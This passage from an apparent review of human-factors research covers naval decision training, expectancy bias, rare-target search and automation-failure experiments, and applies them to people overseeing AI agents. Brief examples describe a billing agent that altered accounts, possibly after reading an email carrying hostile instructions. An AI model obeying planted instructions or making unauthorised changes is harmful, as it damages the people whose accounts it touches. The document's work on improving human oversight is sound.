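Teams also did little to test their beliefs about an aircraft. Turning the ship, for instance, would have shown whether the aircraft changed course to follow, but only one team tried it. Hutchins and Kowalski thought this would have been effective, but they could not mark a team down for not doing it. A few teams pointed a missile-control radar at the aircraft. Captain Carlson had done this to test the pilot's reaction, but the teams did it mostly as a step towards firing.

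They proposed a decision-support display that would show only contacts that might matter and prompt the team when a warning or other action was due. This suits the errors they counted, which were mostly delays and omissions. It would help less if a crew had misidentified an aircraft, because the prompts would be based on the wrong identification. The filter could also cause omissions if designers misjudged which contacts might matter and the crew stopped looking for others.

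### Critical-thinking training

The intervention that dealt most directly with mistaken expectations came from Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*. They analysed interviews with naval officers about nine incidents in which the officers had to decide whether to fire on a contact of unknown intent. Less experienced officers relied heavily on an aircraft's speed, altitude, range and heading. More experienced ones also asked why this country would attack this ship with this aircraft, and they noticed sooner when a situation fitted no familiar pattern. The researchers turned these habits into a method:

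1. **Build a story.** Take the current assessment as true and work out what should have happened already, what should be happening now and what should come next. A story about an attack has to explain the motive, the choice of target and aircraft, and how the pilot found the ship.
2. **Look for gaps and conflicts.** Compare the story with what the crew has observed, and note what is missing and what does not fit.
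3. **List the assumptions that explain the conflicts away.** Check them where possible. If the story needs too many doubtful ones, build another story around a different assessment.
4. **Imagine that the story is wrong.** An infallible crystal ball has declared the assessment false, although the observations are all correct. Explain how that could be. The crystal ball then rejects the explanation and demands another.
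5. **Check whether there is time to think further.** Continue only if the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be costly and the situation is unusual. Meanwhile, prepare for the possibility that the best story is wrong.

In one of the incidents, an officer used this method to assess a slow, low aircraft that approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not answer electronic identification. Everything except its speed suggested an attack, so the officer tried to explain the speed. The pilot might be searching for the ship by eye, but then he would not be flying straight. He might already know where the ship was, but he was not heading directly for it. He might be searching by radar, but the aircraft was emitting no signals. That left the possibility that he planned to fire blind, which the officer found implausible. The officer held fire and pointed a missile-control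 radar at the aircraft, which immediately identified itself as friendly.

The third step resembles scenario fulfillment because it asks officers to make conflicting evidence fit a story, but they do so deliberately and count the assumptions they need. Cohen and colleagues compare each explanation to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. An officer who is good at inventing explanations might still explain away a lot of evidence before that happens.

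A more serious limitation is that the method assumes the observations are correct. If a colleague wrongly reports that an aircraft is descending, every story has to explain the descent. The method can therefore correct a wrong belief about what kind of event is likely, but it offers little protection against a false reading unless someone also rechecks the display.

Cohen and colleagues tested the training in two studies. In the first, 40 officers at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport trained for 90 minutes, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed problems in their jobs. In the second, 35 officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey attended two longer sessions with simulator practice, but there was no control group. The researchers paused each test scenario three times and asked the officers to assess an aircraft, name evidence against an assessment,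 explain that evidence and suggest alternatives.

| Measure (averages per pause, except agreement) | Newport: untrained and trained | Monterey: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence noticed | 0.9 and 1.4 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Explanations of that evidence | 0.40 and 0.68 (not statistically reliable) | 2.57 and 3.25 |
| Alternative assessments | 3.3 and 3.6 (not statistically reliable) | 2.69 and 3.79 |
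| Agreement with the expert, first scenario | 43% and 77% | 60% and 81% |
| Agreement with the expert, second scenario | No change | No change |

In the table, "first scenario" means the scenario in each study in which the training made a difference. The Newport gain of 34 percentage points is large, but it comes from only about 30 people because each officer took just one of the two scenarios as a final test. The Monterey gain was statistically reliable at only one of the three pauses. That study had no control group, so practice with the simulator could also explain part of the gain, and Hutchins and Kowalski had already seen signs of such learning in their own teams.

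The expert was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios, so "accuracy" meant agreeing with his view of an ambiguous case. In the Newport scenario that showed a gain, an approaching aircraft might have been on a search-and-rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more likely to call it hostile, while the expert and the trained officers tended to offer help with the rescue. Either better discrimination or a general reluctance to call anything hostile would produce that result, and Cohen and colleagues did not measure sensitivity and criterion separately. The other scenario showed no change, which is mild evidence against a general reluctance.

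The researchers also treated growing agreement among the trained officers as a sign of accuracy, reasoning that people who see a situation correctly will converge, but the Vincennes crew had converged on a wrong assessment. Confidence tended to rise after training, though not reliably in either study. In a separate test, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found that similar training did not lower Army officers' confidence or make them oversensitive to new information (*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*). This matters for overseers, who would be of little use if learning to doubt their first impression left them unable to act.

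The tests measured whether officers could find conflicting evidence and alternatives when the questions prompted them to, but not whether they would look for them unprompted. The tests also could not show whether officers had learned to judge when to stop thinking, because the simulation was paused while they answered.

### Stress exposure training

Stress exposure training prepares people for the conditions of an emergency. Driskell and Johnston (1998), in *Stress Exposure Training*, divide it into three phases. Trainees first learn how stress is likely to affect their bodies, attention and performance. They then practise skills for coping with it, such as returning their attention to the task after a distraction. Finally, they use those skills under pressure that gradually increases towards that of the real job, because severe stress too early can interfere with learning.

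Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which some participants received the first phase, information about the stress to come, before making decisions on a computer under high stress. These participants reported less anxiety and made fewer errors than people who had received only general instructions. In another experiment, members of three-person teams under stress lost sight of the group's task and concentrated on their own tasks. Teams that had practised teamwork skills under simulated stress kept a broader view and performed better. Driskell and Johnston give no sample sizes or effect sizes for either result.

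They also warn about overlearning, which means practising a task well after mastering it. Overlearning makes a skill last. Soldiers who had overlearned taking apart and reassembling a machine gun made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than a control group. But it can also make people persist with a practised response after it has stopped being correct. For an overseer, this argues for drilling the steps that shut down an AI agent safely until they are automatic, but not drilling diagnosis in the same way, because unfamiliar failures don't follow a fixed sequence as disassembling a machine gun does.

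One TADMUS finding seems to contradict the case for critical-thinking training, in which Cohen and colleagues wanted officers to generate more alternatives. Johnston, Driskell and Salas taught some participants to decide quickly, considering few options and searching for information in no set order, and taught others a thorough, systematic method. The first group did better on a realistic task with ambiguous data and little time.

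Both could be right if thoroughness helps only when there is time for it. The fifth step of the critical-thinking method is supposed to establish whether there is enough time. That judgement is then crucial, but Cohen and colleagues' tests did not examine it. Rogers had only minutes, whereas an overseer who can safely pause an AI agent may have hours, and so has much less reason to settle for the first plausible explanation.

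### Team coordination and the leader's reports

Team adaptation and coordination training taught officers to notice when a colleague was overloaded, offer help, and pass on information before anyone asked. In one version, the tactical action officer also gave the team a short situation report every three minutes. The idea was that people who share an understanding of the situation need to talk less, since they only have to mention what differs from it.

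Green, who took part in the experiment as a student, analysed results from 12 teams in Newport and Monterey. Four teams received no significant training, four received the coordination training, and four received that training plus the regular reports. Observers rated each team from 1 to 7 before and after.

| Group | Performance before and after | Teamwork before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.56 and 3.58 | 3.40 and 3.53 |
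| Coordination training | 3.56 and 4.28 | 3.54 and 4.26 |
| Coordination training and regular reports | 4.69 and 5.52 | 4.56 and 5.42 |

Both trained groups improved in performance by about 0.7 or 0.8 points more than the control group. Green found the effect of training statistically significant (p = 0.011 for performance and 0.008 for teamwork), but he counted each team's high-stress and low-stress runs as separate observations. This turned 12 teams into 24 data points, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is. The two sites also used different observers, whose scores followed different patterns.

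The teams with regular reports scored highest after training, but they had also been more than a point ahead before it. They gained only slightly more than the teams without reports, and Green did not test whether the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The high-stress scenarios did not reliably lower anyone's scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the training protects teams against stress.

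Green warned that the reports could also encourage confirmation bias and suppress disagreement, and he wanted teams to learn to speak up when they held information that contradicted the leader. On the Vincennes, the announcement of a possible F-14 had given the crew a shared but incorrect picture. A rule that people should mention only what departs from the leader's account relies on them noticing the departure and trusting their own reading, so it fails if the account has already influenced how they interpret the evidence.

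Cohen and colleagues suggested a remedy in a team version of their training, which they were still testing in 1998. Leaders' updates would also state what evidence was missing, unreliable or in conflict with the assessment, and team members would play devil's advocate for one another. A person overseeing an AI system could do the same when handing a case to a colleague. If the handover note says "The email probably contained hostile instructions, but the first wrong change came before the agent opened it" instead of "hostile email, quarantined", the colleague has a reason to check the explanation.

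### Debriefing, event-based scenarios and the final test

TADMUS researchers came to think that much of the learning happened after a scenario ended. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris (1998), in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, identify instructor feedback on how a team worked and the team's own self-correction as keys to learning teamwork. Team-leader training prepared officers to run discussions after a scenario.

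*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes the procedure in detail. The scenarios were event-based, meaning the designers inserted timed events that called for particular skills, so observers knew when to watch for which behaviour. After a 30-minute run, the team reviewed the critical events with an instructor, replaying and pausing the scenario on the decision-support display. They then discussed good and poor examples of their own teamwork. After a second run, the officer playing the captain led the discussion with little help, and the team had to recall the examples themselves.

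Drills may have helped cause the disaster, and the Navy responded with more drills, but with two important changes. It made the contacts ambiguous and gave crews feedback on how they reached their decisions. Such feedback can reveal a skipped check even when the crew guessed right.

These scenarios could still create expectations. Observers can score a behaviour consistently only if the designers have decided beforehand what a good team should do, so trainees can still learn to aim for the scored behaviours. In the scenarios that Hutchins and Kowalski describe, the silent aircraft always flew away. A crew that practised on enough of them might come to expect silent aircraft to be harmless, which would make the error made on the Stark more likely. Leaving the ending open also prevents trainees from learning how often their suspicions are correct. A mixture of harmless, harmful and unresolved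 endings would avoid both problems, provided that trainers tell people how the mixture differs from live operation.

Johnston and colleagues say that earlier studies had shown benefits from the decision-support display, team-leader training and guided self-correction, but they give no effect sizes. Their final experiment was to compare eight six-person teams using the ordinary simulator with eight that received the display and some of the training. By mid-1999, four teams in each group had finished and the analysis was under way.

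Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the experimental teams received the display, computer lessons, coached debriefings and a second day of preparation together. Five other teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure. The study could therefore test whether the whole package worked, but not which part of it caused any improvement.

### Evidence of transfer

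Green's experiment offers almost no evidence of transfer, because each team met the same two scenarios before and after training, with only the stress levels swapped. Cohen and colleagues tested transfer better by giving officers a different scenario in the final test. But it came from the same simulator, and the officers again had to judge whether an unidentified contact was hostile. In one scenario of each pair, there was no detectable gain in accuracy, so the benefit did not carry over reliably even between such similar scenarios.

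Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested transfer more directly. Driskell and Johnston describe what appear to be the same experiments. In the first experiment, participants performed a task under either noise or time pressure, received stress training for that condition and performed the task again. They then switched to the condition they had not trained for. In the second experiment, participants switched to a new task instead. The benefits of training lasted through both changes.

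This is encouraging evidence that coping skills transfer, but much weaker evidence about expectancy bias, because the new conditions did not require participants to recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure. Someone who has learned to concentrate under noise can also concentrate under time pressure, but may still mistake an airliner for a fighter. Every participant also received some form of stress training, so the experiments had no untrained group for measuring how much people would have improved through repeated testing alone.

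Outside TADMUS, McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, tested whether the benefit would carry over from a simulator to a real aircraft. They randomly assigned 30 people who had never flown, and those given stress training during simulator lessons performed better in a stressful flight. This is stronger evidence for practical use than another simulator study would be, but it too tested how well people perform a skill under stress, not how they diagnose something new.

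A direct test would have needed a type of failure that was left out of training. For example, officers might have practised on ambiguous aircraft and then faced a colleague who confidently reported the wrong altitude, or a display that swapped two track numbers. The test would also have needed a group trained on predictable attacks. The control groups in the Cohen and Green studies received unrelated activities or no significant training, so the results cannot show that ambiguous scenarios prepare people better than predictable ones, or that predictable ones are harmful.

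Green wrote in 1994 that successful laboratory techniques would then be tested on ships, but the programme's final test, five years later, took place in a simulator at the officers' school. Neither the TADMUS experiments nor the flight study shows whether crews trained with these methods misidentify fewer aircraft on real deployments.

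## Laboratory experiments on practised solutions and rare targets

The TADMUS researchers never trained a group on predictable problems and then tested it on something different. Psychologists have done this since the 1940s with simpler material, such as arithmetic puzzles, to find out whether practice on one kind of problem keeps people from noticing another kind. Researchers interested in airport baggage screening have instead measured how many targets people miss, and how many false alarms they raise, when targets are rarer or more common than they expect.

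### Playing cards in the wrong colour

In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) describe the playing-card experiment that Nisbett's testimony about the Vincennes drew on. They showed 28 students five cards each, for times that increased from a hundredth of a second to a full second. After every exposure, the students said what they had seen. Some cards were normal, and others had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a wrongly coloured one. Even at a full second, they failed to recognise about one in ten of the wrongly coloured cards.

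Until they recognised a trick card, students usually reported an ordinary one. All but one of them did this at some point, and one student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half the students also gave compromise answers for red spades and clubs, such as "purple" or "black in red light". A student who saw red and guessed black would have had little reason to say purple, so these answers suggest that expectation altered what people saw as well as what they reported. The slightly muddy poster paint on the red cards may have contributed, but only 15% of students gave compromise answers for normal red cards in the same paint.

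Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with lines. Learning a frequency changed people's judgements of the lines but not their drawings of them. One possible reason is that these participants learned the frequency during the experiment, whereas the card players had seen black spades all their lives.

Practice with trick cards made students much faster at recognising them. A student whose first card was a trick card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it. This fell to 230 milliseconds after one earlier trick card and to 84 after two or three. Bruner and Postman admit that their design did not separate this effect from general practice at the task. However, practice on normal cards alone gave no benefit, so general practice is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

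This is encouraging for drills, but all the trick cards broke the same rule. The students may have learned to expect swapped colours without becoming any quicker to notice other oddities. In a side experiment, Bruner and Postman used a different oddity, a card with eleven diamonds labelled as a fifteen, but they did not test whether practice on swapped colours made that card easier to recognise.

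Six students who had not yet recognised the card complained that its symbols were upside down, which is how a heart looks to someone who takes it for a spade. Four of them later identified the card correctly, but two never did. Like the billing overseer who saw the four-minute gap, those two had the decisive evidence but kept their original account.

The result is less certain than its fame suggests. *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in the replication atlas of the open-science group FORRT, lists a single replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. They concluded that their findings did not fit the idea that people resist incongruity.

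### The water-jar puzzles

Luchins (1942), in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, gave people puzzles about three unmarked jars of known size. The task was to measure out a stated amount of water. In one practice puzzle the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the first jar once, and then fill the smallest jar twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same formula, B − A − 2C, solved every practice puzzle. Luchins then changed the numbers:

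| Puzzle | Jars A, B and C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Both methods work | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the simple method works | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Anyone who looks at the second puzzle afresh can see that 23 − 3 is 20, but more than 80% of the people who had practised the formula missed this and kept using the formula, according to *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008). 64% of them failed the puzzle that the formula could not solve, compared with 5% of people who had not practised. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

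The last puzzle is the closest laboratory equivalent of a held-out failure because it looks like the practice puzzles, but the practised solution does not work on it. People who have not practised find it easy.

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first puzzle hardly mattered, but he published no systematic evidence for this. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested the claim by randomly assigning 81 students to between 0 and 40 practice puzzles.

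| Practice puzzles | Used the simple method on both of the next two puzzles | Solved the puzzle that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Most people missed the shortcut after a single practice puzzle, but the ability to solve the last puzzle declined only in the groups given 20 or 40 practice puzzles. The six groups averaged fewer than 14 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Fatigue could explain some of the decline, but nearly everyone still solved the puzzles where the formula worked.

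Meanwhile, the students got better at the practice puzzles. Those given 40 took 18 seconds on the last one, compared with 32 seconds for those given only one. An instructor who watched only the practice would have seen accurate and increasingly fast work. Overseers' drill scores can likewise improve while they become worse at handling anything outside the drill.

Warnings helped somewhat. Luchins told some participants to write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth puzzle, and more than half then used the simple method, though some children in the study treated the phrase as just more words to remember. The warning also came immediately before the puzzles where it applied, whereas an overseer might hear a similar warning in training and meet the first unrehearsed failure months later.

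Other remedies did worse. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, reports that Luchins and Luchins tried real jars and real water in 1950 without much success. He also describes evidence that people under time pressure stuck to the long method, while people with more time to reflect gave fewer rigid answers. In an experiment by Harris, stress did not make people more likely to use the formula when it worked, but it made them slower to find the alternative when it failed. If the same is true of overseers, a calm drill will underestimate how long they persist with a practised solution in an emergency.

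### Chess experts and a familiar checkmate

Real experts might know enough to avoid the mistake that people make after a quarter of an hour of practice on jar puzzles. Bilalić and colleagues tested this by giving 34 strong chess players a position that White could win in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every serious player learns early. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit.

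All six grandmasters found the three-move win, as did three of the six international masters. Only two of the 11 masters found it, and none of the 11 candidate masters did, although candidate masters are far stronger than the average club player. The researchers then moved one black piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Every player who had missed the short win now found it, so the smothered mate had kept them from seeing it. The familiar solution had lowered their performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never win a game against them.

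Greater expertise therefore protected players, but only the very best were fully protected. Twelve other expert players, who saw both solutions, overestimated how many candidate masters would find the shorter one, predicting 59%. A training manager who already knows the answer to a scenario could easily overestimate how obvious it is in the same way.

Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed spent about as long looking as those who succeeded, so lack of effort does not explain the difference. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, looked for the cause by tracking the eye movements of another group of candidate masters. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they had already found.

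Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, argue that a person's first idea steers their attention, without their noticing, towards information that fits it. They also report that, once the familiar solution was removed, experts who had seen the original position took 78 seconds to find the short win, compared with 37 seconds for similar experts who had not seen it. They suggest that the same mechanism explains the playing-card results and many everyday biases, but this is still a hypothesis.

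An overseer's own account of a search is therefore poor evidence of how open-minded the search was. The billing overseer could read only the email and still honestly report having considered other causes. Debriefers would learn more from a record of which files the overseer opened, and in what order.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye-tracking study with 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it and kept looking at that part of the board, so expertise did not help on this problem, although the experts played better overall. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

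So experts are most likely to stick with a familiar solution when it is good enough. This suggests that overseers are less likely to persist with remedies that are obviously wrong. But chess players can work out that a move is a blunder before they make it, whereas an overseer may have to try a remedy to discover that it fails. Restarting the billing agent would have seemed to work until the agent altered another account.

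### Rare targets

The second group of experiments concerns how often targets appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Real screening involves even rarer targets. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

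The extra misses come mainly from a stricter criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, reports this as the consistent finding in the literature it reviews. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz reached the same conclusion. As misses rise, false alarms usually fall.

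Wolfe and Van Wert proposed a leading explanation that involves two thresholds, which are how much evidence a person needs to call an item a target and how long they search before giving up. An overseer reading an agent's log also has both thresholds, since they must judge how suspicious an entry has to look before they flag it and how much of the log to read before closing it.

### Carrying a criterion from drills into service

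The following example uses invented numbers. An overseer trained on cases of which half were failures has very good sensitivity (d′ = 3) and a neutral criterion of 0. The overseer then reviews 10,000 live sessions, of which one in 1,000 is a failure. The table shows the results if the criterion stays at 0 and if it becomes stricter during the live reviews.

| Stage (invented figures) | Criterion | Failures caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
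|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from training | 0 | 9.3 | 667 | 1.4% |
| After some months | 1.0 | 6.9 | 62 | 10% |
| Later still | 1.5 | 5.0 | 13 | 27% |

At first the overseer misses fewer than one failure in ten, but about 99 alarms in 100 are false, so it is sensible to raise fewer alarms. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion is about 0.8. Drift towards that value is an improvement, and drift past it is harmful. A manager who tracks only the share of alarms that are real will see steady improvement throughout, even as the overseer comes to miss half of the failures.

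*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) provides direct evidence for the first row of the table. In the experiment, 48 students played firefighters in a virtual burning building. They had to find explosive cylinders among 25 cylinders that differed only in width, and then rescue a trapped person. Half trained with an average of six explosive cylinders and half with an average of two. Before the test, the researchers truthfully told everyone whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same.

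Participants who moved to a building with fewer hazards than they had trained with removed more harmless cylinders than those who faced a similar number in both. This happened under both high and low stress, even though the instructions were accurate. An overseer who trains on frequent failures may therefore need more than a briefing on the true failure rate. Practice at a rate closer to the true one would correct the bias better.

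The study did not find the opposite error, as people missed few hazards in any condition, even when they had trained with two and then faced six. Each person had only six test trials, without feedback, so the study shows how people behave just after a change but not whether the habit fades.

Whether the criterion later drifts towards misses seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and others in which people looked for blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. When the cells were rare, both novices and experts became stricter if they learned whether each answer was right. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. In some simpler sorting tasks without feedback, people instead broadened the category as true examples became rare.

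Feedback in live oversight is probably one-sided. Overseers usually learn of their false alarms, because somebody investigates and finds nothing, but a failure they miss may never be discovered. That imbalance would make the criterion stricter than full feedback would, although the laboratory studies did not test this.

### Hasty answers and genuine misses

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit in 1,400 pictures each. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. People had apparently seen many of the rare targets but pressed "no" out of habit before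 they could stop themselves.

The remedy for such errors is an undo button, which could help an overseer who approves an agent's actions one after another and realises a second too late that the last one was wrong. For irreversible actions, a short delay before they take effect would serve the same purpose.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the finding applied to radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They cited a large study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Caruso and colleagues report that later studies did find the effect in radiologists. The dispute has therefore shifted from whether professionals are affected to how many of their misses come from haste.

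Two later papers show that haste only partly explains why people miss rare targets. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people frequently missed some types of rare target even when they could correct their responses. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) describes experiments in which people looked for two kinds of target at once, one much rarer than the other. Half of all trials contained a target, so people did not get into the habit of answering "no". They still missed the rare kind more often, sometimes while looking straight at it.

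This second design is especially relevant to drills because it separates the overall rate of failure from the rate of each kind of failure. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found a much larger gap in data from millions of trials of a mobile game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been worse at recognising the rarest items because they had hardly ever seen them, so the data cannot show how much of the gap came from expecting them too little.

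An overseer could therefore expect failures as often as they occur and still overlook the kinds that were missing from training. More drills on the same three failures would keep the overseer alert to those three, but wouldn't help them notice the agent that lost a line from its notes.

### Bursts of frequent targets and inserted tests

Wolfe and colleagues found that a brief block of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, can counteract the drift towards misses when placed between long blocks of rare targets without feedback. People became readier to report targets, and stayed so when the targets became rare again. Caruso and colleagues explain that people took the failure rate in the brief block as a guide to the rate in the blocks without feedback.

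In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues had 125 American screeners search simulated bags in five blocks. Threats were rare in every block except the fourth, where they appeared in half the bags. The screeners missed more threats when threats were rare, as students do, but they did better in the last block than in the first three. They all completed the blocks in the same order, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The experiment also could not show whether the improvement would last through a week of real shifts.

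The burst works by creating the same false expectation that led Tai's firefighters to remove harmless cylinders. Whether it helps depends on the overseer's current criterion. In the invented example, a burst would help the overseer in the last row and harm the one in the first. A monthly refresher with frequent failures could therefore help experienced overseers whose criterion has become too strict, but could be a poor last exercise before a newcomer's first live shift.

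Airports use a more continuous version, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. Tai and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that raising the frequency of targets in baggage images and mammograms reduced expert participants' misses in experiments. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Inserted tests can include only the failures that their designers have imagined, whereas a second reader, though expensive, may notice others. The results on ultra-rare items suggest that inserted tests need to include as many different kinds of failure as possible.

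### Professionals and the order of evidence

Most participants in these experiments learned a task in minutes and performed it for about an hour. Under such controlled conditions, researchers can show that practice or rarity causes an error, which is impossible when investigating a single accident. However, these experiments cannot show how long the effect of a month's training lasts, or whether checklists and colleagues in a working control room would catch the error. Their stimuli also have a known right answer and take seconds to judge, while an overseer may spend an hour piecing together what an agent did. Studies of professionals doing their own work are therefore needed to address Klein's doubt that trained people misreport clear information.

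Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but asked them to ignore this and judge the prints alone. Three said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original judgement. The sample was very small, and examiners sometimes reverse themselves without any misleading story, but these were experts doing a familiar task with evidence they had judged before.

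Fingerprints from crime scenes are often smudged, so expectations can affect how people read them more than how they read a number on a display. Klein's objection is therefore strongest where the evidence is clear. The logs of AI agents contain both clear and ambiguous evidence. A timestamp is as clear as an altitude reading, but judging whether a series of actions was sabotage or a mistake is more like interpreting a smudged print.

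In 2008 Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking as a remedy for DNA laboratories. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. The analyst can still revise that interpretation, but the record shows what changed and what the analyst had learned in between.

*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) gives some idea of how withholding context can affect analysts' conclusions. Two analysts who knew the details of a rape case had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. The researchers gave the same data to 17 other analysts without those details. Only one agreed, while four called the data inconclusive and 12 excluded the suspect. Differences between laboratories may account for some of the disagreement. The study also tested only the absence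 of context, not sequential unmasking, in which analysts receive the context later. Researchers have better evidence that context misleads examiners than that sequential unmasking corrects this in everyday casework.

Overseers would have to adapt the procedure, because they cannot judge an agent's actions without knowing its task. Before opening the alert, they could read the task along with the log and record the earliest action that broke the instructions. In the billing case, the overseer would then have recorded the first wrong change before having a hostile email to explain it.

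## Experiments that trained operators with automation failures

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology came closest to testing whether practising with one kind of automation failure prepares people for another. Operators used a computer aid that was nearly always right but could miss a fault or misdiagnose one. Some operators practised with one of these failures and later encountered the other.

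### The simulated life-support system

The task, called AutoCAMS, simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five automatic subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions in the cabin within set limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. The aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

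Operators can check the aid's work against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer can log what each operator looked at and when. Operators must also record one reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appears at unpredictable moments, which leaves them less time for checking.

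The log provides two measures of complacency. The first is how many readings a person opens per minute while the aid reports nothing wrong, which shows how closely the person is watching for faults the aid might miss. The second applies after an alarm. For each diagnosis, the researchers list the readings relevant to verifying it and calculate what share of them the person opened before ordering the repair. Someone who opens three out of four scores 0.75. A low score therefore means the person checked too little, not just less than other people did.

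### Missed alarms in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following instructions. The students first learned to diagnose faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training, though every diagnosis it gave was right. For the other half, it handled all ten correctly.

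The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth and handled the rest correctly.

| Measure in the test | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
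| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with missed alarms clearly helped operators handle them. The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to about eight people in ten and two in eleven, a large effect in a very small sample. The group that had received only a warning caught up by the second missed alarm, so they apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning.

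The practice had no measurable effect on the other failure. Both groups left about 40% of the relevant readings unopened when they verified a diagnosis, so there was plenty of room for improvement. This comparison covers the first nine faults, before the automation had failed in the test. It is cleaner than the comparison of errors on the fourteenth fault, because by then the warning-only group had also met two missed alarms, so both groups had experienced that failure, though not equally often.

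Students who habitually checked diagnoses were more likely to catch the wrong one. On the first nine faults, those who later caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. How closely students scanned the display for missed faults between alarms did not similarly predict whether they would question a diagnosis.

### Trust in one function at a time

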